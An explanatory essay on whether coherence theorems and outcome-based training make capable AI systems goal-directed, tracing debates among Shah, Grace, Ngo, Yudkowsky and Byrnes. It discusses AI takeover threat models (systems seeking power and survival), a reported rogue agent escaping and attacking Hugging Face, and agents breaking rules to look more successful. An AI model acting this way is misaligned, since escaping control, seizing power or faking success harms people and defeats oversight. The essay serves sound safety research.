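# Task success and coherence arguments: whether useful AI must consistently pursue outcomes

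## What coherence arguments prove and what they leave open

Coherence arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent (anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a computer program) should choose between options. They conclude that an agent whose choices break certain rules of consistency will do worse, by its own preferences, than it could have done. Economists and philosophers use these arguments to defend a standard account of rational choice under risk. People who work on AI safety have used them to predict the behaviour of AI systems far more capable than any they could study. They reasoned that a very capable system would not keep making choices that defeat its own preferences, so it would come to pursue goals consistently, and that a powerful system that consistently pursues the wrong goal is dangerous.

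Critics have disputed the middle step of that reasoning since at least 2018. Coherence arguments restrict how an agent's preferences fit together, but not what those preferences are about. One proposed answer is that users supply the missing restriction because they want systems that deliver results. How much this answer must establish depends on what coherence arguments prove on their own.

### Preferences, utility and the money pump

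Here, an agent prefers A to B if it chooses A when both are on offer. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay one cent for the fruit it prefers. It starts with an apple and gives a trader the apple and a cent for a cherry. It then trades the cherry and a cent for a banana, and the banana and a cent for an apple. It has an apple again, but three cents less. It has no new reason to refuse these trades, so the trader can repeat them until the agent runs out of money. Decision theorists call this a money pump. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, repeats a version by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which somebody who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland wastes a lot of money on taxis between the three cities.

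The agent could have refused every trade and kept both the apple and the three cents, so its strategy was dominated. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), an essay critical of coherence arguments, defines strategy A as dominated by strategy B if A is worse than B in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. If the agent didn't care about cents, it would have lost nothing of value to the trader. A similar example in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) addresses this by assuming that the agent prefers any fruit to none and can buy fruit with money, so each coin it loses is fruit it could have had.

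Most choices involve chance, and on the standard account an agent should make them by maximising expected utility. The agent gives each outcome a number, its utility. For each available action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. If an apple has a utility of 10, a banana 6 and a cherry 0, a coin toss between an apple and a cherry has an expected utility of 5, so the agent should choose a guaranteed banana over the toss.

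John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known justification for this rule in 1947. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a known probability for each, and it has four assumptions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This rules out the circle of fruit.
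- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B keeps that preference when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

The theorem shows that any agent that meets all four conditions always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility under some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

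The utilities summarise preferences the agent already has. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, and under the theorem ten numbers are enough to reproduce every choice among them. The theorem doesn't restrict what those numbers are. A system counts as an expected utility maximiser if its choices fit the pattern, whatever goes on inside it, so it doesn't have to calculate anything.

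A coherence argument combines a theorem of this kind with something like the money pump. Agents that satisfy the axioms maximise expected utility, while agents that violate them can end up choosing dominated strategies. An agent that reliably avoids dominated strategies therefore maximises expected utility. The clearest money pump exploits intransitive preferences, and people still dispute whether agents with incomplete preferences risk any such loss. The usual exposition in AI safety is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. Applied to AI, the argument is that if humans could foresee an inconsistency that would leave a superintelligent system worse off, the system could presumably find it too, and would fix it unless the fix did more harm than the inconsistency. Such a system should therefore look to humans like an expected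 utility maximiser.

### World states and histories

In the theorem, an outcome is whatever the agent has preferences over, and the outcome space is the set of all outcomes. The two most important candidates for outcomes are world states and histories. A world state is how things are at one time, regardless of how they came about. A history is the full sequence of situations and actions. Suppose two neighbours are both at home on Sunday evening, each 200 euros poorer than on Friday. One spent the money flying to Paris and back, and the other dropped it in the street. In terms of place and money, they have reached the same state through different histories. An agent with preferences only over such states must be indifferent between the two weekends, whereas an agent with preferences over histories can prefer the one in Paris.

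Katja Grace, who wrote most of the AI Impacts page, uses a trip to Paris in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) to show how preferences over histories answer the money pump argument. The traveller pays the airline twice and ends up back where the journey began, just as the fruit agent does after paying the trader, yet has no complaint. The same defence works for the fruit agent. If it prefers a history with three trades to one with none, its three cents bought something, and none of the four axioms forbids that preference.

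Taken strictly, the defence always works. After one circuit the agent is slightly older and remembers three more trades, so the apple it buys back is not quite the option it gave up. An observer who describes options in this much detail can never show that an agent has traded in a circle, because no option occurs twice.

Defining outcomes as world states has the opposite problem. The money pump argument then has force, but a final world state leaves out how it came about, which matters for much of what people want. For example, a runner who wants to win fairly cares about how she reached the finish line as well as whether she came first. How much coherence arguments prove therefore depends on the choice of outcome space, which has to be justified separately.

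### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed just how little remains when the outcomes are histories, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any policy, meaning a rule that fixes an action for every possible history. Then define a utility function over a history h and the next action a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

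An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum for a step. Over 100 steps it scores 100, the highest possible total. An agent that departs from the policy even once scores at most 99. The proof doesn't depend on any fact about the policy, so it holds for every policy.

Shah's best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches. Its movements accomplish nothing and it has no recognisable aim, yet it maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to each twitch it actually makes. No trader can use it as a money pump either, because it responds to every offer by twitching. Shah adds an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, and another that follows a table listing a randomly generated action for every history. Both maximise expected utility in the same sense as the robot.

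Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) made the same observation earlier, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, a study of agents that can rewrite their own goals. They remarked in passing that any policy is optimal for the utility function that assigns 1, the maximum, whenever the latest action agrees with the policy. Their agents run forever and weight utility at step t by γ^(t−1), with γ between 0 and 1, so the policy earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest total their framework allows.

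Shah's version needs a correction, which came out in the comments on the post. The function works if the run never ends or has a fixed length, but it can fail if the agent's actions affect how long the run lasts. Suppose the robot sits on a table, and its third twitch will tip it over the edge and end the run. If it twitches all three times, it scores 3. If it keeps still at the third step, it scores 0 for that step but can then twitch ten more times. Each of those twitches scores 1, because the policy prescribes a twitch after every history, including this one, so the total is 12. Constant twitching is therefore not the best policy under its own utility function. The fix is to award nothing after the agent first departs from the policy. Keeping still at the third step then scores only 2, which is less than the 3 for twitching.

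*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a proof that avoids the difficulty by giving a reward of 0 to any action the policy might take and −1 to any other. The policy then totals 0, the highest possible score, however short the run. The proof does not need whole histories, because the reward depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. It works because the reward can depend on the action, so any outcome space that includes the agent's own actions is wide enough to make every behaviour optimal.

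With the correction, the result is a mathematical fact, but people dispute its importance. The function can't be used to predict what the robot will do, because writing it down requires already knowing all of it. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a later defence of coherence arguments, objects that coherence was only ever a claim about utility over specific things, such as the final state. That seems right as an account of how the arguments should work, but it also concedes Shah's point, because someone then has to say which things these are and why a given AI system would have preferences about them.

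Shah denies that we can infer from an agent's intelligence alone that it is goal-directed, meaning roughly that it acts to bring about certain results across varied circumstances. (Shah leaves the term to intuition.) In a comment on Grace's essay, he described an argument he had kept hearing. According to this argument, a superintelligent agent will follow principles of rationality and so satisfy the axioms, which means it can be modelled as an expected utility maximiser. The supposed conclusion is that it will gather resources and power, because they are useful for almost any goal, and kill everyone. This last step doesn't follow, because the twitching robot can also be modelled as an expected utility maximiser even though it doesn't gather resources or power.

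The same reply applies to the related worry that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. If a function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others wrongly assigns 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe, the resulting harm is a stubbed toe. Slight errors become catastrophic within a special family of utility functions, those concerned with large features of the world, and coherence alone does not imply that an agent has a utility function of this kind.

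Shah argues that an agent could have an accurate model of the world, including how to bring about all sorts of results, without any of this knowledge affecting its actions. This is his reply to the objection that a twitching robot is not intelligent and so tells us nothing about systems that are. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that is a fact about people, or about the processes that produce agents, and doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences. Shah leaves open the second route, on which AI systems turn out goal-directed because humans are likely to build them that way. He also expects a system that explicitly represents a utility function and maximises it to be goal-driven most of the time, since a function that somebody can write down has to be fairly simple. In 2021 he still thought it a fair assumption, on balance, that a superintelligent system would care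 about things, but he did not find this obvious and mentioned expert systems and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as cases where the description might not fit.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts the construction but rejects the conclusion that many readers drew from it. Shah's argument concerns what coherence strictly implies. Grace points out that the useful question for forecasting AI is what coherence makes more likely, and an argument can greatly change how likely different behaviours are without ruling any out.

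Grace also argues that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can rationalise its behaviour. An assistant program might buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accept $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for no more than the original $5 bought. An observer could explain these choices perfectly by inventing a preference, such as a taste for agreeing to offers. But if the program actually prefers that the user have a membership, have a better one and save money, and weighs these preferences differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. Either the program or its makers then have a reason to change it. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying a conversation, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or to the sea.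 The cars look the same from the street, but only the second is likely to drive off once the couple inside agree.

The pressure towards coherence can come from the agent's own efforts to reform itself, from the people or selection processes that produce it, or from competition with more consistent rivals. Grace guesses that it generally pushes towards goal-directed behaviour. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to come to value one exact sequence of trades. Once it stops undoing its own work, it will also get further in whatever direction it was pushing. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different plans similarly wastes effort, even if none of them means to obstruct the others. Few reforms would produce a twitching robot, because AI systems with anything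 like preferences will probably start out with ordinary ones, about money, points or clicks.

These hypotheses are plausible, but Grace offers them only as hypotheses. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have lived under it for hundreds of thousands of years, yet many still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. Engineers may improve a machine much faster than evolution improved people. AI Impacts lists four conditions that must hold before an agent reforms itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be a logical relation among preferences it cannot easily inspect. The likely loss must be big enough to be worth attention. The agent must treat the loss as a reason to change, though it might equally conclude that the loss was fine because each trade leading to it was good. And it must be able to alter its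 own preferences. The pressure also does not affect some odd preferences. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is perfectly consistent, so it has no internal reason to change.

In the comments on the essay, Grace and Shah found that they disagreed less than either had thought. Grace distinguished between weakly and strongly having goals. An agent weakly has goals if it "has some sort of drive toward something, at least sometimes". It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, which she equates with maximising expected utility. Coherence gives an agent that weakly has goals a reason to become one that strongly has them. It gives no such reason to an agent with no goals, so the claim that intelligent machines will weakly have goals needs some other argument. Shah replied that this was basically right, and that he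 had wanted to point out that the step from "intelligent" to "weakly has goals" is relatively weak. They also agreed that it is unknown how strong the pressure toward coherence is for agents between having no goals and being maximally consistent. It might become substantial as soon as an agent has the slightest goal, or it might stay weak until the agent is already close to maximal consistency.

### What would count as maximising utility

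Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, broadly agreed with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), but found the issue more complicated than Shah had. The theorem describes preferences at a single moment, among lotteries with known probabilities. A working AI system acts over time on its own uncertain estimates, so applying the idea to it requires a different definition of coherence. Ngo tried two definitions and later added a note that he was no longer confident in either.

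Ngo raised the same difficulty in reply to Grace. If utility maximisation is a matter of behaviour alone, then by Shah's construction every agent is a utility maximiser. Grace avoids this by appealing to preferences inside the agent. But her footnote suggests that an internal preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes over others across a range of circumstances, which again describes behaviour. Ngo therefore complains that he does not know what "anything that weakly has goals has reason to become an expected utility maximiser" means for a real system, and he thinks nobody else does either, rather than that the claim is false.

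Ngo compares utility to the health points of a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die of too much damage, but that doesn't mean a human body contains such a quantity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also writes on AI risk, answered that if doctors could use arguments like the coherence arguments to rank patients by health points, that would be a great advance, even with "damage" left undefined. Ngo agreed about ranking patients, but he would not want anyone to design an artificial liver by asking which design has the most health points. He thinks people make that kind of mistake when they reason about the design of advanced AI in terms of utilities.

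The analogy does not show that the concept can't be fixed, and Ngo says he hopes further work will fix it. But it does help identify the problem with Grace's definition. The phrase "across a range of circumstances" does not exclude the twitching robot, because Shah's function already covers every history and hence every circumstance the agent could meet. The word "outcomes" could exclude it, provided it means results that are the same however the agent reaches them. Coherence arguments take the outcomes as given, so a different argument is needed to show that an AI system has preferences over results of that kind.

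## The argument that usefulness supplies the missing outcomes

One candidate appeals to the people who use AI systems. Somebody who hires a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, wants a working program. An agent that spends the night adding a feature, removing it and adding it again is no use to them, even if it prefers nights of that sort. If developers keep the systems that finish the work and retrain or discard the rest, the survivors will be consistent about finished work, whatever the theorems permit. People state the argument in different ways, but it needs five steps:

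1. Users want results, such as working software, profits or proofs. This is an empirical claim about users.
2. Developers select and train AI systems on those results. This is an empirical claim about current practice and a forecast about future practice.
3. A system that works against itself on those results scores worse than it could have done. This is a logical claim, provided that better results always raise the score.
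4. Selection therefore favours systems that are consistent about those results. This is an empirical claim about how training works.
5. As systems become more capable, they will therefore act more and more as if they had preferences over world states. This is a forecast.

A system works against itself, in this sense, if it could have got more of every result in question with the same means. Suppose a coding agent has ten hours to fix bugs and speed up a program. It fixes three bugs and makes the program 4 per cent faster, when it could have fixed five and made it 6 per cent faster. Every grader who gives credit for both will mark it down, however they weigh bugs against speed. If it had instead fixed seven bugs and made the program 2 per cent faster, that would not show it was working against itself, because it might put more weight on bugs.

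The logical step is secure because it follows from the definition. The others depend on how people build and use AI.

The claim about users is true but incomplete, because users often also care how an agent reaches an outcome. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) considers agents that make phone calls on people's behalf. Such an agent shouldn't keep calling somebody who doesn't answer, call outside business hours or skip a required authentication step. Breaking these rules often makes the agent look more successful, and a reward based only on the final result cannot express them. A developer who trains an agent only on results may therefore get one that is more single-minded about results than its users are.

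Developers train on results, though not exclusively. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, and an algorithm adjusts it so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more common. Outcome-based training scores only the final result. The best-known form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the result, for example by running tests on code. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get a large amount of this training. They still get much training on human feedback too, which rewards the answers people prefer. People may prefer an answer for its tone or tact, so this training doesn't select purely for results in the world.

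It is harder to say whether the balance will shift. Shah has long favoured process-based training, which rewards the steps a system takes instead of the final result. But he never objected to outcome-based training on short tasks with checkable results, and worries more about its use on long tasks where success is hard to define. When reasoning models were about a year old, he saw some signs that developers would extend outcome-based training to those tasks too, but he didn't consider the question settled.

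The step from scores to selection can also fail. Training penalises an inconsistency only if it lowers the system's score on the tasks that developers grade. If those tasks last an hour, training won't penalise an agent that starts undoing its own work after a week. Removing an inconsistency might also make the system worse at something else, so the best-scoring system could be one that keeps it. The argument gives a reason to expect pressure towards consistency, but the strength of that pressure still has to be measured.

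The last step has a different problem. By Shah's construction, even the twitching robot acts as if it had preferences, so the forecast is empty unless "as if" has a stricter meaning. One of Shah's readers proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest computer program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as an expected utility maximiser. For the robot, a program that prints "twitch" over and over is far shorter than one that models the whole world and works out which twitch scores highest. A chess program is different, because although an observer could in principle predict its next move by working through its code by hand, it usually works better to ask which move would help it win.

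Shah replied that this proves too much. Many people without technical training can best predict their laptop by imagining that it has goals, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. His reply counts against a version that depends on what a particular observer knows. It has less force against the version about the shortest program, since an engineer could predict the laptop without mentioning goals. The proposal's author added that a goal-directed thing needn't be dangerous. A mouse is goal-directed too, and on this view a system is more dangerous the more powerful the optimiser that its best model describes. On this reading, the forecast is that the best way to predict AI systems will increasingly be to ask which action would bring about a given result.

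### Earlier versions

Shah had considered an argument of this kind himself in *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* (2019), the sequel to his post about the twitching robot. One argument it examines is that people build AI to help achieve their goals, so economic efficiency will lead them to want AI that pursues goals. Shah pointed out that this shows only that the person and the AI together should be goal-directed. For instance, a person could give the AI a new instruction every morning, and the AI could plan only for that day. He didn't think such a system would necessarily be safe, since a lot can go wrong in a day.

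Shah is willing to set aside the robot example once someone gives a reason of this sort. He also used a thought experiment to show why the theorem alone can't establish that a superintelligent AI would be dangerous. It involves a universe without chance, in which an AI predicts everything perfectly. Anyone who fears a superintelligent AI in our universe should fear it there too. But without chance, the theorem requires little more than transitive preferences, and it would be very strange if that alone implied that the AI would kill everyone. The danger has to come from which outcomes the AI ranks highly.

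Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents, but he doubts that every useful planner must be one. His example is Google Maps, which finds a good route and leaves the driving to a human, without trying to acquire anything for itself. A critic replied that Google Maps works inside a model of the world that somebody gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system has to construct its own. The critic also thought it made little difference who carries out the plan. A human who follows a plan without understanding it is just an extension of the machine, and a human who does understand it might as well let the machine carry it out. This second point seems too quick, because a person who reads a plan before acting can refuse it.

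In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Ngo had the best-known discussion of what successful plans have in common. Yudkowsky described an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. It has lost an apple, although each trade may have looked sensible at the time. A training process that removes such losses makes the agent's decisions more consistent with each other, and no single part of the agent needs to enforce that consistency everywhere. Yudkowsky compared this to a laser, in which the photons all travel in the same direction. A limited agent will only be approximately consistent, but on his account its power comes from how consistent its decisions are.

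In a follow-up exchange, Shah and Yudkowsky tried to agree on a summary. In Shah's version, a plan with a large effect on the world soon goes wrong unless somebody or something forecasts what will happen, anticipates obstacles and searches for ways around them. Developers select systems that can do impressive things, so they will eventually select systems that reason in this way. This selection doesn't determine the plans' goals, and most goals give a system reason to survive and gain power. Yudkowsky objected to parts of the wording, especially the suggestion that catastrophe follows unless people find a way to constrain the goals. He preferred to say that people should expect catastrophe by default. He also asked people not to call this his main argument, because he had tailored it to Ngo's questions.

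According to the five-step argument, capable systems will be good at steering towards some unspecified outcomes. The argument from usefulness adds that these will include the results users ask for. But a system can pursue those results with perfect consistency without caring about them for their own sake, as an employee can finish every project on time to get a promotion. High scores on users' tasks therefore don't show what the system would pursue if the tasks stopped serving its other aims.

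Ngo suggested several ways to get useful work from an AI that doesn't pursue outcomes in the world. People might use systems of limited ability to help with safety research, or general systems that state plans without carrying them out. A system might also choose plans partly for properties such as deference to a human user, as well as for what they achieve. Yudkowsky thought the first idea was close to a contradiction, since any system that did enough good safety research would already be dangerous. He also argued that a plan powerful enough to save the world is dangerous for people to carry out if nobody understands it. According to Shah's summary, Yudkowsky accepted that people could in principle build systems with constraints or other kinds of aims, but expected these features to weaken the reasoning that makes a system useful. The exchange did not settle whether they do, which is an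 empirical question.

Ngo also had a more basic complaint. He thought Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism, meaning the choice of actions for their expected results, wasn't clear enough to yield predictions. He compared it to the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which Soros can apply to almost anything, and asked for a successful prediction made in advance. Yudkowsky answered that this was the wrong test for this type of idea. Nobody expects calculus to predict a new planet, he argued, and the proper question is how we know that some real thing comes close to the abstraction. That seems a fair question, and the argument from usefulness tries to answer it by saying that real systems come close because people train them until they do. But this answer depends on facts about training, so Ngo's request for predictions remains reasonable.

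### Yudkowsky's reply to Shah

More than seven years after Shah's post appeared, Yudkowsky answered it in a comment. The comment dates from the second half of 2026, since it mentions an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* quotes a Reuters report that a rogue AI agent began escaping on July 9 and attacked the company on July 11.

Yudkowsky repeats the story of the agent that trades fruit in a circle and loses three cents. He argues that if an AI learns in almost any environment that grades later outcomes, strategies that go in circles will be graded down. He thinks the same is true of biological organisms, which in daily life mostly behave as if they ranked their desires. He anticipates the objection that the AI might have an unlimited preference for histories that contain circular trades, and answers that reinforcement learning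 would "crush out" preferences like that. He concludes that Shah lost track of what the original argument was about, though he also asks whether he has missed something himself.

Suppose, for example, that a developer grades an agent by how much money it has after a hundred steps. An agent that completes ten circuits of the fruit trades ends up 30 cents poorer than one that refuses them all, so it gets a lower grade, and training makes refusal more common. This happens even if the agent prefers the history with ten circuits, because the grade depends only on money.

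The example also shows that Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on his assumption that the training environment grades later outcomes. If the developer graded the agent on fruit and ignored money, the ten circuits wouldn't lower its score, and training wouldn't remove them. If the developer rewarded each trade, training would produce more trades. The assumption reasonably describes much current training, but it isn't part of any coherence theorem.

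He cites the Hugging Face attack as confirmation, saying it succeeded because the AI had not formed preferences over histories that would have left it too incoherent to hack anything. The attack is good evidence that at least one system could sustain a difficult project long enough to do damage. It is weaker evidence for his explanation, because an agent might gain that ability through other parts of its training, and one success doesn't show what else the agent would pursue.

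### Why outcomes matter, and what follows if they do

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the argument needs two parts. The first explains why the agent cares about outcomes. The second shows that if it does, and is highly competent, it will seek things like resources and its own survival, a tendency called instrumental convergence. Byrnes read Shah as saying only that both parts are necessary.

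Byrnes accepts that Yudkowsky's point about training supplies the first part. Developers may train AI to care about outcomes, and with RLVR they already do. He objects that Yudkowsky's earlier writings tended to assume this part without saying so, and he thinks the omission matters in practice. Byrnes very strongly expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but no theorem rules out the alternative, and people who want to make AI safe might be able to use that possibility.

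In a separate comment, Byrnes names three arguments for expecting AI that cares about outcomes and will be ruthless in getting them: the external competition argument, the internal competition argument and the training argument. The first is that AI developers or AI systems may face a worldwide race in which ruthlessness wins. The second concerns competition within a single system. An earlier comment under Shah's post similarly suggested that if part of an AI is goal-directed, that part will tend to get rid of behaviour that isn't. Shah thought this plausible but pointed out that a proof would have to assume something about the other parts, since otherwise they might win instead.

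Byrnes considers the training argument the strongest of the three, though he says that all three point in the right direction and none is airtight. He also thinks the details of the training argument explain why it doesn't fully apply to today's language models and applied even less to earlier ones. If he is right, a current model that is only partly consistent in pursuing outcomes is weak evidence for or against the forecast. More useful evidence would be a change in models' consistency as outcome-based training makes up more of their overall training.

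The discussion then turned to whether the first part is a coherence argument. One commenter argued that the term covers a wide class of arguments, including the one in Yudkowsky's comment, and that many of them do lead to goal-directed behaviour. The commenter said critics pick a very narrow meaning and refute it, and should at least suggest another name for the wider class. Byrnes replied by separating two claims in Yudkowsky's comment. The first is that developers will keep using RLVR on long tasks, which selects agents that are effective at steering towards outcomes. The second is that such agents, as they become more effective, will act like utility maximisers with consistent preferences. He thinks people have always used "coherence argument" for the second claim and never for a prediction about what developers will do.

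This disagreement over words dates to about a year after Shah's post, when a friendly reviewer used "coherence argument" to include the claim that nobody could get you to hand over limitless money for nothing. Shah suggested saying "coherence theorems" for the narrower idea, and noted that no theorem forbids handing over the money. Shah himself might do it because the other person shared his aims and could spend it better, or because he valued their happiness.

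Byrnes seems right about the usual meaning, but the label matters less than the fact that the two claims could fail for different reasons. Developers could abandon outcome-based training because of a new law or a better method, and the theorems about consistent preferences would still be true.

### Whether the argument is circular

Byrnes also warned that it is easy to derive goal-directedness from coherence if the definition of coherence already includes it. The usual arguments suppose that an agent does well by its own preferences. If someone instead defines a coherent agent as one that is effective at bringing about future outcomes, the conclusion that coherent agents bring about outcomes is, as Byrnes says, partly trivial. There is no obvious reason to call an agent incoherent if it satisfies its own preferences as well as possible and those preferences aren't about outcomes.

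The opposite mistake is to define goal-directedness so broadly that even the twitching robot qualifies. As Grace notes while reconstructing Shah's case, being goal-directed in that sense cannot imply a risk. A useful definition must exclude something, and anyone arguing for the risk must then give evidence that AI systems will meet that definition.

The argument from usefulness can meet this requirement if people name the results before they look at the behaviour. Suppose a user writes a set of tests on Monday and an agent works on the code until Friday. The user can then check how many tests pass and compare that with what the agent could have achieved in the time. The agent might fail, or it might reach the same result by a different route and get the same score. The test results are therefore outcomes of the kind that the coherence arguments left unspecified, and nobody chose them to fit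 what the agent did.

Another critic of Shah's post made a similar point about the bacterium *E. coli*, which has limited energy and swims in search of food. If a biologist assumes that food is the outcome and energy the resource, they can use coherence theorems to make definite predictions about how the bacterium should swim. If those predictions turned out to be false, the biologist would learn something about the bacterium or the pressures that shaped it. Shah agreed that the theorems have content in such cases, and that it's often easy to see what counts as a limited resource for a particular system. He objected to applying them to an abstract "intelligent agent" about which nobody has specified anything.

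The charge of circularity therefore applies to an argument that defines coherence as effectiveness, but not to the five-step version. That version, however, has to defend its claims about users, developers and selection with evidence, since consistency alone contributes only the claim that a system which wastes its means gets less done. Being effective at producing a result is also different from having a preference for it. A printed book of chess openings can help somebody win many games, but it has no preference for winning. The argument needs the system to keep finding ways to reach the result when circumstances change, and a good score on familiar tasks is only partial evidence of that.

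### The classroom stock market

Byrnes illustrates the missing part with a play stock market that a teacher sets up for a class of teenagers. The students don't care how much pretend money they end up with. They want the displayed prices to match their favourite funny numbers, such as 666. Byrnes says the coherence theorem will fail here, because the market will be full of obvious chances to buy low and sell high that nobody will take.

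Suppose the teacher will pay 100 pretend dollars for each share at the end of the lesson, and everybody knows it. A pupil with 10,000 dollars wants the share price to be 666, so she buys 15 shares at that price for 9,990 dollars. At the end she gets 1,500 dollars for them, which leaves her with 1,510, a loss of 8,490. Whoever sold her the shares has 8,490 dollars more than if they had kept them.

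A commenter replied that pupils like her will soon run out of money, and that players who trade consistently will then dominate the market, even if hardly anyone in the room set out to be consistent. Markets push towards coherence in this way whatever their members want. This is clearly right with the figures above, as long as somebody in the class wants money. After buying 15 shares, the pupil can't afford a sixteenth, and the next seller will have to accept less.

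Now suppose everybody wants the price to read 666. Two pupils can sell one share back and forth at 666 dollars all through the lesson. After every second trade, each has the same money and shares as before, and the displayed price never changes. Neither goes broke, because neither is trying to profit from the other. The commenter's reply therefore depends on at least one player who cares about money, or on a rule that takes money from players who trade badly. Byrnes answered along these lines, saying that the dispute is about whether an AI system cares almost exclusively about outcomes.

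The funny-number pupils might also become careful with money for their own reasons. A pupil who wants the price to read 666 just once can spend everything on it without regret. But if she wants it to read 666 in every lesson this term, she needs money next week, so she has a reason to buy as few shares as possible today and to sell when the price suits her. She still doesn't value money for itself, but because her preference now concerns a lasting result, she will look much more like an ordinary trader.

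Developers who grade an AI on results act both as the player who wants money and as the teacher who sets the rules. They can also change more than a market can. A pupil who has gone broke can no longer move the price, but she may love the number 666 as much as ever. Training changes the AI itself, so it can remove the liking as well as the trades. Grading on results favors removing the liking only if it loses money in the games that developers grade.

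## What follows mathematically once outcomes are fixed

Suppose an online shop puts an AI agent in charge of its marketing and judges it by the sales it makes on a fixed monthly budget. The agent buys advertising at $50 per extra sale but declines to offer discounts that would bring in extra sales at $20 each. Moving $100 from advertising to discounts would lose two sales and gain five, a net gain of three for the same money. If the owner cared more about cash, the agent could instead cut $100 of advertising, win back the two lost sales with $40 of discounts, and save $60. As long as the owner wants more sales and more money, some other plan beats the agent's, however she weighs one against the other.

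Unlike a money pump, this loss doesn't require a trader to exploit the agent. It arises because the agent pays two prices for the same thing, and it stops when the last sale costs the same through both channels. This assumes that sales through the two channels are equally valuable. If customers who come through advertising return more often, the agent may have been right to pay more for them, though an owner who counts only this month's sales would rate it lower for doing so.

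*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives a larger example. Robert, a hospital administrator, has a budget of $100 million and wants to save as many lives as he can. A liver transplant for a five-year-old costs $1 million and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses saves an expected hundred. If Robert pays for the transplant but turns down ten dialysis machines, he saves one life with money that could have saved thirty. If he could not save more lives by moving money between options, then some price per life, say $500,000, fits all his decisions, meaning that he accepts the options that cost less per life and rejects those that cost more.

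This works even if Robert doesn't value money itself, because he could have spent each dollar on saving somebody else. He doesn't need to have a price per life in mind either. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no option falls in between, any price in that range describes his choices equally well. The rule also requires each option to be small compared with the budget. For example, Robert can't afford a $200 million programme that saves 100,000 lives, even though it costs only $2,000 per life.

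### Several results at once

Robert might value a child's life above an old person's. If he moves $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children, he no longer saves as many lives as possible, so we can't judge his consistency by whether he saves the most lives. Yudkowsky instead looks for waste within each category. In his example, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange. She would have done better not to trade, however many apples an orange is worth to her.

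This assumes that Alice wants fruit. A commenter on the same essay supposed instead that each apple is worth −2 to her and each orange −7, as they might be if she had to get rid of them. Her holdings are then worth −23 at the start and −21, −18 and −17 after the three trades, so every trade was an improvement. The argument from usefulness can avoid this problem, because the user decides which direction is better for outcomes such as sales or passed tests.

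Yudkowsky claims that if no set of relative values fits Alice's trades, some rearrangement would have left her with more fruit. He presents this as an intuition and not a proof, and the exact version for several results needs an extra condition. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the amounts of n results that a plan produces, and assume two things about the agent's situation:

- No achievable plan improves one of the results without worsening another.
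- The set of achievable results is convex, which means that if two combinations are achievable, so is every mixture of them, such as halfway between.

Then there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, none negative and not all zero, such that the agent's plan gives the highest achievable value of

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

A graph shows why when there are two results. Put one result on each axis and mark the agent's plan as a point. Any point above and to the right of it is better on both, and by the first assumption the agent can't reach it. Neither this better region nor the region of achievable plans has dents, so a straight line through the agent's point can separate them. The line can't slope upwards, or it would cut into the better region. Its slope is a rate of exchange between the two results, and the weights express that rate. Every achievable plan lies on the line or on the side away from the better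 region, so none has a higher weighted sum than the agent's plan. With more than two results, a flat surface replaces the line, and the general fact is called the separating hyperplane theorem.

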